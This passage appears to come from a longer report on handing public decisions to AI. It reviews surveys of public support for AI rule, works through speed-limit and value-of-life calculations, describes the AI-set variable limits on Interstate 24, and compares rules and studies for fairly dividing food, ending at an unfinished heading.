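Most of the penalty disappeared when politicians passed the AI's proposal. Participants rated this arrangement about as fair as the existing process and about as likely to produce a good budget. It still scored 0.26 lower on input legitimacy, presumably because citizens had even less influence over the AI's proposals than over their politicians. The AI alone and the shared arrangement scored so similarly on reaching the budget's goals that the difference could be due to chance.

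These effects are small by the usual standards of social science. The participants were unpaid volunteers, better educated than the general public, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Later research found more favourable views of AI's output. Pickering and colleagues cite work by Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) in which people trusted AI almost as much as human experts to produce efficient, effective results, although people in the UK still strongly preferred a human to make the final decision. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* also cites a 2024 study in which over 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest.

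### What people think democracy is for

If people care about having a say as well as about results, their willingness to accept an AI should depend on what they want from democracy. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2023) tested this with 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74, before the launch of ChatGPT. It asked about six uses of AI, from routine office work to making decisions for politicians and standing for election. Only routine office work scored above the midpoint, and support fell as the AI's authority grew. But about one in ten respondents gave the two most far-reaching uses an average score at or above the midpoint.

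König also measured five ideas of what democracy should be. People with a liberal-democratic idea want competing views to be heard and want to be able to keep challenging decisions. Those with a technocratic idea want to leave policy to experts, while those with a populist idea think politics should carry out the single true will of the people. People with a post-democratic idea are happy for professional politicians to govern without involving them. Those who hold the fifth idea, majoritarian relativism, consider all opinions equally valid and want government to supply whatever most people currently prefer.

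People's acceptance of AI in office work or as an adviser depended mostly on their general optimism about AI, and little on their ideas about democracy. Those ideas did matter when the AI would replace politicians. Liberal democrats and populists were less willing to accept that, while post-democrats and majoritarian relativists were more willing.

This pattern makes sense if people judge an AI ruler by what it would take away from them. Someone who values the right to challenge a decision would lose something important, but someone who only wants the government to deliver what the public likes may see no loss, provided that the AI is good at finding out what that is. The post-democrats are also content to leave politicians alone, so their willingness to accept an AI looks like part of a general willingness to let others decide.

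People who favour rule by experts were no keener on an AI ruler than other people were, although the arguments for the two are similar. König suggests that they may have human experts in mind. The lack of a link is less certain than his other findings, because a weak positive link appeared when he used only some of his questions about technocracy.

His results come from one country, and they can't prove that people's ideas about democracy cause their attitudes to AI. König thinks it less plausible that attitudes to AI shape ideas about democracy, because people form their basic political views over many years and had hardly thought about AI in government when he asked them. That seems right for 2022, but it may be less true of people who have grown up with chatbots since then.

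### What one paragraph about risk can do

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested whether learning about the risks of delegation changes people's minds. They treated AI as an agent that carries out a task for a principal. Principals have always had trouble controlling agents who know more than they do, and the researchers thought AI would worsen three problems, which they call dependency, contestability and assessability.

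Dependency means that the state loses the staff and skills it would need to do the work itself, so revocation becomes impractical even if it remains legal. Contestability is people's ability to challenge a decision. Assessability is the ability to understand how the system reached a decision, so an assessability problem is a problem of opacity.

The experiment had 1,198 British participants, selected to resemble the population in age, sex and party support. Each read randomly assigned versions of three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare claims and the risk of releasing someone on bail. In one version human officials did the work as they do now, and in another an AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The remaining versions described the same benefits and added a paragraph on one of the three problems.

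Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel they had less control over government decisions. Their sense of losing control, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 0.36 from an average of 4.14 in the version with human officials.

Adding one paragraph about a risk had a much larger effect. The sense of losing control rose to about 5.4 whichever risk people read about, and trust fell below its level among people who read only about human officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk said the state should use less AI. Among those who read only about human officials, 45.4% wanted it to use more, but the working paper gives the same figure for another measure in this group, so one of them may be an error.

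The comparison isn't entirely fair to AI, because no version described the same faults in human officials. A tax office run by people can also be hard to understand, slow to hear appeals and dependent on one employee who is about to retire. The experiment shows that these faults put people off, but not whether they do so more when a machine has them. To test that, the researchers would need to add a paragraph about opaque or unaccountable officials to the human version.

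The tasks were also far more modest than ruling a country. An AI ruler would carry greater risks, since nobody could take its power back. People polled after hearing only about the benefits might well answer differently once an opponent had explained this.

Safeguards can increase support. Pickering and colleagues describe a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues (2023) on using AI to process permit applications. Support was higher when the system was accurate and transparent and people could easily appeal, and lower when private companies were involved. Appeals let people challenge a decision and transparency helps them assess it, so people seem to respond both to the risks and to credible ways of reducing them. It is unknown whether the same safeguards would make people accept an AI that writes laws.

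### Does distrust of politicians drive people to AI?

The usual explanation for support for rule by AI is that people have lost faith in politicians. Diego Rubio and Donald Kendal both explained their organisations' poll results this way. The Collective Intelligence Project similarly argues that people's trust is moving from governments to chatbots.

According to IE's 2019 report, as Starke and Lünich quote it, 25% of Europeans were in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country". The press presented this result as a choice between AI and politicians, and Rubio linked it to distrust. If the survey question used the quoted wording, it did not mention politicians, and the link to distrust was Rubio's interpretation of the answers.

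The British data don't show that people who trust government least are the most willing to let an AI decide in politicians' place, as they should be if the explanation were right. Pickering and colleagues found that an extra point of trust changed support for delegation by 0.02, or by −0.01 after allowing for attitudes to AI, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, people with the least trust could be at most about 0.3 points more willing than people with the most, which is a smaller difference than fear of AI makes.

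In Japan, by contrast, people who trust their government more seem slightly more willing to let an AI take over from it. Each extra point of trust in government added 0.05 to support for delegation, or 0.03 after allowing for attitudes to AI. This may be because they expect the government to choose a good AI.

In Germany, König found some support for the explanation. People who were less satisfied with how democracy works were a little more willing to see AI replace politicians. So were people with low trust in institutions such as parliament and the courts, when he tested trust without his other measures of discontent. But political disaffection, the feeling that politicians fail to represent people like oneself, made no significant difference in his main analysis, although it is the closest of his measures to what Rubio and Kendal have in mind. König concludes that the evidence for the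 explanation is weak.

The EU experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that discontent with politicians makes people favour AI. Participants gave the existing budget process only 1.90 out of 5 for input legitimacy, so they hardly thought politicians were listening to them, but they still rated the AI lower. Discontented people may want more influence for themselves.

Trust in other people also tends to go with support for AI. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), American respondents who said that most people can be trusted agreed more strongly with developing AI further than those who said one can't be too careful (1.11 against 0.89). The question was about developing AI, and someone may want better AI without wanting to be governed by it. Still, distrustful people seem unlikely to be natural supporters of rule by AI, since they are less keen on the technology to begin with.

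Distrust could matter without showing up in these surveys. General suspicion might put people off all new forms of power while disgust with politicians draws them towards a replacement, and the two effects could cancel out. Willingness may also depend on whether someone trusts AI *more than* politicians, which the British and Japanese survey didn't measure. Finally, so few Britons accept delegation that there is little variation for distrust to explain.

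In the UK, Labour had come to power four months before the survey, which gave right-leaning respondents a new reason to distrust the government. These respondents were also more willing to delegate. Because the regression controlled for ideology, it may have removed part of the effect of distrust, though that effect would have to be large for distrust to remain a plausible explanation.

Distrust could also result from people's views about AI. Wuttke and colleagues changed people's trust in government just by describing how it used AI. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) reports experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy than those who read that it creates jobs. If a survey finds a link between distrust and views about AI, we can't tell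 from the survey whether the distrust came first.

Some people may simply like chatbots. In CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026), Jeff Sebo, who directs a centre on minds and ethics at New York University, points out that a chatbot is always available and answers every question patiently, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. On this account, the main reason people trust AI more than government could be that they like chatbots or that they dislike politicians.

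In Britain, Japan and Germany, people who expected good things from AI were more willing to let it replace politicians. Optimism probably explains at least part of the support in America too, though the political scientist Robert Wyllie thinks that liking for technology explains little. He told The Washington Times that young American voters are generally pessimistic about technology, so the 41% of them who would let an AI control most public policy can't be expressing optimism. But those 41% could be more optimistic than young voters as a whole.

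On present evidence, distrust is at most a minor reason why some people would accept an AI ruler. It may still affect how they answer a particular question, especially one like Rasmussen's that opens by reminding them how unhappy the country is with its politicians.

### An experiment that would settle it

Little of the research so far was designed to answer this question. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, but only 12.4% used survey experiments, which can show what changes people's answers.

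A good experiment would start by measuring how much participants trust politicians and AI. A random half would then read a true account of politicians breaking their promises, and the other half would read something neutral. Next, the researchers would offer each participant a replacement for politicians in a specific decision, such as setting speed limits. Half would get an AI and half a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021) is a partial precedent because it compares how legitimate people find decisions by algorithms and by humans and takes account of their trust in each.

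The citizens' assembly is an essential comparison. If reading about broken promises raised support for the AI and the assembly equally, it would show that people want politicians replaced and don't much mind by whom. Only a larger rise for the AI would suggest that distrust draws people to machines in particular. A further version could let parliament overrule the AI, to test whether distrustful people want a ruler or would settle for an adviser with more influence.

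Such an experiment would need about 2,300 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra rise of 0.1 points, if answers varied as much as British answers on delegation did. Each group would then be larger than the 2,117 Japanese respondents used to calculate the 2024 survey's averages. Detecting an extra rise of 0.2 would take about 580 people per group. Asking people to choose between politicians and the replacement, instead of rating the replacement from 1 to 5, would also help to distinguish among the many Britons who gave delegation the lowest rating.

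A short text can't reproduce years of disappointment, so researchers would also need to survey the same people every few months, through scandals and changes of government. If distrust is the cause, people should become more willing to accept an AI ruler after their trust in politicians falls, and less willing when a government they like takes office.

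## Setting a speed limit: what calculation leaves undecided

Setting a speed limit can look like the routine technical work for which people most readily accept AI. Engineers have measured for decades how speed affects journeys and crashes, so a computer with good data might seem able to find the right limit without a vote. A hypothetical road shows how much of the decision the data can settle.

The road is 10 km long and carries 20,000 vehicles a day, each with one person inside. Everyone drives at exactly the 80 km/h limit, and on average two people die there every five years. Should the limit go up to 100 km/h?

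### Minutes against deaths

At 80 km/h the trip takes seven and a half minutes, and at 100 km/h it takes six. Each driver saves a minute and a half, which adds up to 182,500 hours a year. If an hour is worth $20, the time saved is worth $3.65 million a year.

The deaths are harder to predict. The usual tool is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson tested in his 2004 thesis. In this model, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed:

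$$\text{fatal crashes after} = \text{fatal crashes before} \times \left(\frac{\text{speed after}}{\text{speed before}}\right)^{4}$$

Driving a quarter faster therefore multiplies fatal crashes by about 2.4. If each fatal crash kills one person, deaths on the invented road rise by about 0.58 a year, from 0.4 to 0.98.

The higher limit would save 182,500 hours and cause 0.58 more deaths each year. To compare the two, someone has to put a dollar value on a life. Dividing the $3.65 million value of the hours saved by 0.58 gives a threshold of about $6.3 million per life. The calculation supports 100 km/h if a life is valued below that threshold and 80 km/h if it is valued above.

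The fourth power may be too low. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) combines studies with data from after 2000 and puts the exponent for deaths at 5.5. Elvik and colleagues suggest that modern brakes and stability control may have made small differences in speed matter more, because a driver can now avoid a crash at 50 km/h that is still unavoidable at 55. But they had only 18 estimates for deaths, and a different formula, in which every extra km/h raises deaths by about 8%, fitted the data just as well. The choice of formula greatly changes the number of deaths predicted on the invented road.

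| How deaths rise with speed | Deaths a year at 100 km/h | Value of a life at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth power (Nilsson, one death per crash) | 0.98 | $6.3 million |
| Power of 5.5 (Elvik and colleagues) | 1.37 | $3.8 million |
| About 8% per km/h (Elvik and colleagues) | 1.98 | $2.3 million |

Real drivers also follow the limit less closely than the invented ones. When Norway lowered the limit from 80 to 70 km/h on 741 km of road, average speed fell only from 75.3 to 71.2 km/h, according to one of the studies Elvik and colleagues used. If raising the limit on the invented road added only 4 km/h to the average speed, the answer would flip at about $10 million under the fourth-power rule, because the first few km/h save the most time for each extra death.

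*The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, an earlier review of 115 studies, found that changes in speed affect safety less in towns than in the countryside.

Better data could settle all of these questions, and an AI might well settle them sooner than a traffic department would. But even with perfect predictions of travel time and deaths, somebody would still have to decide how much a life is worth before choosing between a limit of 80 and one of 100.

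### What a life counts for

Governments already use such a figure, the value of a statistical life. It comes from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so that is the value of a statistical life. None of them has agreed to die for that sum or knows whose death it would prevent.

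The current American figure for transport is also $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department updates the figure for prices and real incomes. It was $9.1 million for 2012, and the first figure, in January 1993, was $2.5 million, according to a memo by the department's general counsel (Gribbin, 2008, in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*). Prices have slightly more than doubled since 1993, so the first figure is worth about $5.6 million in today's money.

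Under the fourth-power rule, the calculation supports raising the limit on the invented road if it uses the 1993 value, but keeping it if it uses the current one. If the system could pick any limit, it would choose about 92 km/h with the older value and 77 km/h with the current one. Whoever sets that weight therefore sets the limit, even if they have never seen the road. The $20 an hour is also a weight, and doubling it would raise the flipping point to about $12.7 million.

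Data on what people pay to avoid risks can be used to estimate the value of a statistical life, but they can't show that a government ought to weigh lives by what people pay. Rich people can pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk, so a government that followed this measure strictly would set lower speed limits in rich districts. A government that uses one figure for the whole country has decided to value people's lives more equally than their spending implies.

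A government must also decide whether a child's life should count for more than an adult's. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, decided to count the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult value. It withdrew the policy on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk, a regulatory news service. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Economists can study how much more parents pay to protect a child than to protect themselves, but that doesn't settle whether the state should count the child double. The answer would change the speed limit on a road past a school.

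### What the sum leaves out

The calculation so far includes only hours and deaths. It leaves out noise, exhaust fumes and serious injuries, as well as any effect on children on foot other than their deaths. If faster traffic frightens parents into driving their children to school, fewer children will be near the road and fewer may die on it. That fall in deaths would count as an improvement in safety, even though the children no longer walk to school.

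The total also stays the same whoever bears the risk. The people who save a minute and a half are all drivers, while some of those who die may live beside the road and own no car. One could give more weight to residents' deaths, because residents get nothing in return for the danger. That would be a choice about fairness, like choosing a rule for sharing out food.

Anyone who accepts a limit of 80 km/h has accepted some trade between deaths and saved time, even if they say that no number of saved minutes can justify a death. Two people die on the road every five years at that limit, and fewer would die at 60. Letting drivers choose their own speeds doesn't avoid the problem. *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety* concludes that limits are necessary because free choice is unlikely to give the best results.

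A designer can add noise, injuries and the children's walk to the objective, but must choose a weight for each. A more complete calculation therefore contains more of these choices than a crude one.

### The signs on Interstate 24

Since 8 March 2024, an AI has set speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, by controlling 67 sets of overhead signs. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually adjusts itself to get more reward. They trained it entirely in a traffic simulation, where they assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs.

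Every 30 seconds, the program picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each set of signs. It uses only five numbers: the speed of traffic near the sign, the share of time that vehicles occupy the road there, the same two measurements at the previous sign, and the limit that the next sign ahead is about to show. It receives no information about noise or who is in the cars.

Engineers and officials put several bounds on it:

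- From one sign to the next, the limit can fall by at most 10 mph, as American rules on road signs require.
- The limit has to stay close to the actual speed of traffic.
- No sign can exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road, which is 70 mph in most places and 65 or 55 in others. Staff at the traffic centre can set a different maximum, for example during roadworks.
- A single sign can't show a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it.

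Signs with a 70 mph maximum displayed about 98% of the program's choices unchanged in the first six months. Across all signs, the share was lower, at 81% for traffic towards Nashville and 87% for traffic away from it, mainly because the program repeatedly chose 70 mph where the maximum was lower.

The reward also has weights. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023), the design paper for the system, gives a weight of 0.5 to keeping traffic moving, 0.3 to safety and 0.2 to matching the limit to congestion. "Safety" here means that limits step down gently from sign to sign, and the reward does not include deaths or injuries. The researchers found the three weights by trying different values and keeping those that performed well. This search still depended on human judgement, because the researchers first had to define good performance. They chose to measure it mainly by the length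 of queues and by how much speed varied along the road.

The program never has to answer the question on the invented road. People set the maximum, and the program temporarily lowers it when there is a queue ahead. Nobody wrote the rule it follows, so it has a small mandate, with very little discretion. Delegation makes sense here because a council could not vote every 30 seconds.

### Did it make the road safer?

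The AI is better at warning drivers than the hand-written rules it replaced. Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same traffic data from 15 mornings in June 2024. When traffic ahead was moving at under 30 mph, the AI had posted the 30 mph warning in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the older rules, and both gave similarly few false alarms. The AI also reacted to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, while the older rules took just over two minutes.

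The evidence on crashes is weaker. The paper's abstract reports a 26% fall in the crash rate, but that figure appears to be the sum of two percentages in the results section, a 14% fall and a 12% rise. Crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month while the signs were showing lowered limits, and rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month at other times. The monthly total barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3, but traffic grew by 6.6%, so the risk per vehicle probably fell a little.

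These figures also cover the signs' first year, from June 2023, and the older rules controlled the signs for most of that year, so the figures can't show that AI prevented crashes. On Interstate 95 in Virginia, the rate of fatal and injury crashes fell 22% after another system of variable limits was introduced, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). The drop suggests that changing the limits may matter more than which program changes them.

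Deaths are too rare to help much in judging the system. The US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), a summary of Tennessee's own evaluation, reports that fatal collisions on the corridor fell from nine a year to eight, a change that could easily be luck.

Here too, drivers seem to have lost some time in exchange for safety. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) found that crashes caused by an earlier crash fell by 13.8% after the signs were introduced, but that rush-hour congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, probably because of the system's cautious settings.

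A more aggressive system might save more time. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay on a 5.6 km stretch of the same motorway, though nobody has achieved this modelled result on the road. Tennessee's traffic managers have ruled out some of the more unusual ways of smoothing traffic because they want limits close to the actual speed, which are easy to explain to motorists. They may have given up some speed for signs that people can understand, and they could not have used a traffic model to decide whether that was worth it.

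### Officials have weights too

Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that officials also trade lives against minutes, often without admitting it or even noticing. A council that keeps the invented road at 80 km/h acts as if a life were worth more than $6.3 million. If it also refuses to pay $2 million for a footbridge that would save one life, it acts as if a life were worth less than that. It could save more lives for the same money by using one value for both decisions, but it may never find out, because nobody wrote the figures down. A machine that minimises a total needs someone to give it the weights first, and it then applies them to every road.

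Even officials who write their figures down can be inconsistent. The two evaluations of Interstate 24 put the return on each dollar spent at $1.13 (Gu and Han) and $4.98 (Tennessee's report). They covered different parts of the project, so the gap doesn't prove that either is wrong. But they also gave future benefits different weights. Gu and Han reduced a benefit by 7% for each year of waiting and counted ten years of benefits, while Tennessee used 3.1% and fifteen years. A benefit of $1 a year therefore adds up to about $7 under Gu and Han's assumptions and almost $12 under Tennessee's.

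The reply assumes that the machine follows the weights people state, which is true of a simple formula. On Interstate 24, the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are public, but they were used to train the program, and a driver can't work out from them why the sign shows 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest further work to understand the program's internal logic. A language model like Diella's has no stated weights.

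A government can also state its weights without delegating the decision to an AI. The US Department of Transportation already has to prepare an economic analysis for all its regulations, and its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists set values for lives and travel time. A council could likewise be required to publish its value of a life, and the AI's calculation, before it votes on a limit. The AI would then only assist the council, and publication would expose a hidden weight as well as delegation would.

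Delegation prevents the council from departing from its own figures under pressure. This is useful when the pressure comes from a haulage firm, but harmful when it comes from parents who have noticed that children no longer walk to school. A parliament could get much of the benefit by fixing the value of a life in law, letting an AI work out the limits for thousands of roads, and keeping the power to change the value or overrule a result. An AI ruler would also choose the value of a life, and its skill at predicting crashes would not be evidence that it had chosen well.

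None of the polls described earlier asked who should set speed limits. Since support in several surveys fell as the AI gained authority, the public would probably accept the signs on Interstate 24 more readily than a machine that chose the value of a life. Gu and Han found that Interstate 24 drivers in the slow lane nearly always kept to the posted limit, perhaps partly because of traffic joining and leaving, while those in the fast lane often ignored it.

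## Distributing food: which division counts as fair

Everyone on a road has the same speed limit, but a sack of grain that goes to one village can't also go to another. Sharing out food is an allocation decision, a public decision that divides benefits, burdens or risks among people. A machine seems well suited to it because it has no cousin in either village. But a machine can't divide anything until someone gives it a rule, and people have seriously defended at least four:

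- Equal shares: send out the same amount for each person.
- Equal outcomes: leave each person with the same amount in the end.
- Priority to the worst off: make the person with the least as well off as possible, then the person with the next least, and so on.
- Greatest total: make the amount that everyone receives, added together, as large as possible.

### A hundred sacks for two villages

Suppose a government has 100 sacks of grain to divide between a nearby village of 60 people and a remote one of 40. All the grain sent to the nearby village arrives in good condition, but half of the grain sent to the remote one spoils on the way.

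| Rule | Sacks sent (near, remote) | Sacks received per person (near, remote) | Sacks that arrive unspoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 60, 40 | 1.0, 0.5 | 80 |
| Equal outcomes | 42.9, 57.1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 71.4 |
| Priority to the worst off | 42.9, 57.1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 71.4 |
| Greatest total | 100, 0 | 1.67, 0 | 100 |

To find the equal outcome, let $x$ be the number of sacks for the near village and set the two rations equal:

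$$\frac{x}{60} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(100 - x)}{40}$$

This gives about 42.9 sacks for the near village and 0.71 of a sack for every person in either place.

If 100 sacks of grain are sent out in equal shares, the remote villagers receive half as much as everyone else because some of their grain rots on the road. Sending them more, so that everyone receives the same amount, corrects this, but 29 sacks rot. Sending everything to the near village wastes nothing but leaves 40 people without food. A machine could apply any of these rules without favouring anyone, but its impartiality doesn't settle whether people should get less because they live at the end of a bad road.

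Equal outcomes and priority to the worst off give different answers if the only lorry to the remote village holds 40 sacks, so that people there can get at most 0.5 each. Equal outcomes would also limit the near village to 0.5 each and leave 30 sacks unused in the warehouse. Priority to the worst off would give the near village the other 60 sacks. The levelling-down objection in philosophy is that equality can make some people worse off without helping anyone.

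Economists can put most of these rules on a single dial, using a formula from Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on inequality. The machine looks for the division that makes this total as large as possible:

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is what person $i$ receives, and $\varepsilon$ determines how much more an extra handful of grain counts when it goes to someone who has little. (At $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula becomes a sum of logarithms.) For the two villages, the best division satisfies

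$$\frac{\text{remote ration}}{\text{near ration}} = \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

where the ½ is the fraction of grain that survives the journey. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, everything goes to the near village. At 1 the rations are 1.0 and 0.5, the same as under equal shares. At 2 they are 0.86 and 0.61, and at very high values both come close to 0.71. Every division between the two extremes is therefore optimal for some value of $\varepsilon$. Spoilage records can't tell anyone which value to use, just as crash records couldn't supply the value of a life.

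*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) describes a thought experiment about an objective that sounds complete but isn't. Some researchers want an algorithm that gets the most food to the most people who visit a food bank. Their first attempt gives everyone the smallest possible amount, except the last person in line, who gets all the rest. This meets the objective because all the food is given away and everyone gets some, but hardly anyone would call the division fair.

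None of the four rules, as stated here, is based on need. If the near village has just brought in a harvest, a government may prefer to equalise the total food people have, including their own stores as well as what the lorries deliver. It would then have to decide whether a family that saved grain last year should get less than a family that didn't.

### Asking a language model for the fairest division

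A government that didn't want to choose a rule could describe the villages to a language model and ask for the fairest division. The answer would still follow some rule or mixture of rules that nobody had chosen. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) investigated which rules models follow. It gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten small problems from an earlier study of people, repeating each problem 100 times per model.

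One of the paper's examples shows how far the rules can diverge. Three goods are worth 45, 20 and 35 points to Ann, and 35, 40 and 25 points to Ben. If Ann gets the third good, Ben gets the first and the second is thrown away, each has 35 points. If Ann gets the first good and Ben gets the other two, they have 45 and 65 points, which is the highest possible score for whoever ends up with less. Giving Ann the first and third goods and Ben the second produces the greatest total, with 80 points for Ann and 40 for Ben.

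People chose equal outcomes much more often than the models did. In a problem where only one division left everyone exactly equal, 32.6% of people chose it. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. In another problem, which included money to share out along with the goods, 55.1% of people used the money to make everyone equally well off, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of the other models'.

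The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of ready-made divisions. GPT-4o then picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama almost never did. GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have had trouble finding equal divisions, rather than a preference against them. Giving a chatbot a rule also doesn't guarantee that it will follow it. When the researchers described GPT-4o as caring about inequality, it minimised inequality in only about 17% of its responses, and the other models did worse.

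Those models date from 2024. Newer ones are much better at arithmetic but still don't judge fairness as people do. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people who answered the same questions. Each person and model had to imagine being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, and say whether their own share was acceptable or they would swap it for another pirate's. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the person it was matched with 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a far smaller model.

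The models were stricter than people about which shares they found acceptable. When a division met one of three standards of rough fairness, people who could see everyone's items found their share acceptable 86% of the time, compared with only 19% for GPT-5.6-Terra. Most models also never made a swap that helped another pirate but worsened their own share, though a good number of people did.

The 19% doesn't show how GPT-5.6-Terra would treat the two villages. The pirate was judging her own share, whereas an official divides other people's food. The test also left out need, which matters most in a famine. But in both studies, the models' standard of fairness changed with the form of the question, so a ministry that reworded its request to a model could change the rule for dividing food without noticing.

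Strict fairness standards can also do harm. Han and colleagues point out that an exactly fair division often doesn't exist when goods can't be split. A model that required an exactly fair division might block a delivery that both villages would have accepted.

### Letting donors and recipients build the rule

Another way to choose a rule is to ask the people it will affect. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food and takes it to organisations that serve people in need. Its staff used to decide which organisation got each donation. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with the charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and staff to build an algorithm for this task.

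Each participant repeatedly chose which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as the poverty of the area, the length of the drive and how recently they had received food. A program inferred from the choices how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could also set the weights by hand, and then keep whichever version represented them better.

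When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an organisation more points the higher it ranks on each list. A staff member sees the top-ranked organisations and makes the final choice, so the system only assists.

The researchers set each group's share of the vote by averaging what participants thought it should be. Staff got 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. In tests on past donations, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the drives longer.

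This small-scale result is encouraging because the people who built the rule knew the work and could see the effect of their answers. In a national version, someone would have to decide what share of the vote recipients should have compared with taxpayers, which might be harder than choosing between the four rules. *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that people tire of repeated consultations when nothing comes of them.

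Human allocation was not especially fair to begin with. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a programme that finds food banks for truckloads of food that buyers have rejected. One manager matched each load by hand, checking which food banks had room, and a small share of the possible recipients ended up with most of the donations. This needn't mean favouritism, since a busy manager will naturally call the food banks that usually say yes. The remedy in the paper's title, "the power of two choices", is a standard computer science technique that picks two candidates at random and gives the load to the one that has had less.

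### Letting food banks say what they need

Feeding America, a network of more than 200 American food banks, once tried to divide food fairly by weight. It offered each truckload first to the food bank that had received the fewest pounds for the number of poor people it served. This system took little account of what was in the truck, so a food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes could be offered more potatoes.

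In 2005 the network switched to auctions. Each food bank now gets a budget in an artificial currency called shares, which it uses to bid for truckloads of food twice a day. Food banks that serve more poor people get more shares. A food bank can save its shares for something it badly needs. Spent shares go back into circulation, so no food bank runs out permanently.

In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), the economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the auctions, estimates that the new allocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks got 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones. This division was much less equal by weight than the queue was meant to be, but each food bank had chosen its own mix of quantity and quality. The $115 million estimate is based on what the food was worth to the food banks, judging by their bids, and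 doesn't measure how many people went hungry.

The auctions still require a fairness rule, but it now applies to the power to buy food instead of the food itself. Somebody has to set each food bank's budget, and that decision determines how much a poor person in Idaho counts relative to one in Chicago.

### Can a central computer know enough?

The success of the auctions fits an argument against central planning that the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and exists only in pieces scattered among many people. Planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Prices do better because people act on what they know when they buy and sell, without having to explain it to anyone.

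Suppose a driver in the remote village knows that the grain spoils at a flooded crossing, and that a longer track would cut the loss from half to a fifth. If the grain went that way, dividing it for equal outcomes would give everyone 0.91 of a sack instead of 0.71. An allocator that had only last year's average for spoilage would keep planning for a loss of half, however good its calculations were.

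One reply to Hayek is that better data could close the gap. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that a computer could quickly solve the equations that markets solve by slow trial and error. The reply is much stronger now. Sensors can report damp grain from inside a lorry, and a language model could read the driver's voice message about the track along with ten thousand others. Hayek was thinking of planners with statistical tables, and some of the knowledge that couldn't reach them could reach a modern system.

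More data helps less when people gain by giving false information. If villages get more food by reporting more hunger, they will exaggerate. Bidding discourages this, because a food bank that overbids for cereal has fewer shares left for the next truck. A central allocator would need inspectors or some other deterrent. Data can also contain mistakes. In Telangana, a state in southern India, officials halted delivery of about 15,000 new ration cards because the cards for 22 villages were all printed with one village's name, according to పోలంపల్లి, in the Telugu newspaper report *స్మార్ట్ కార్డు.. తప్పులతడక*.

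### The widow with a car

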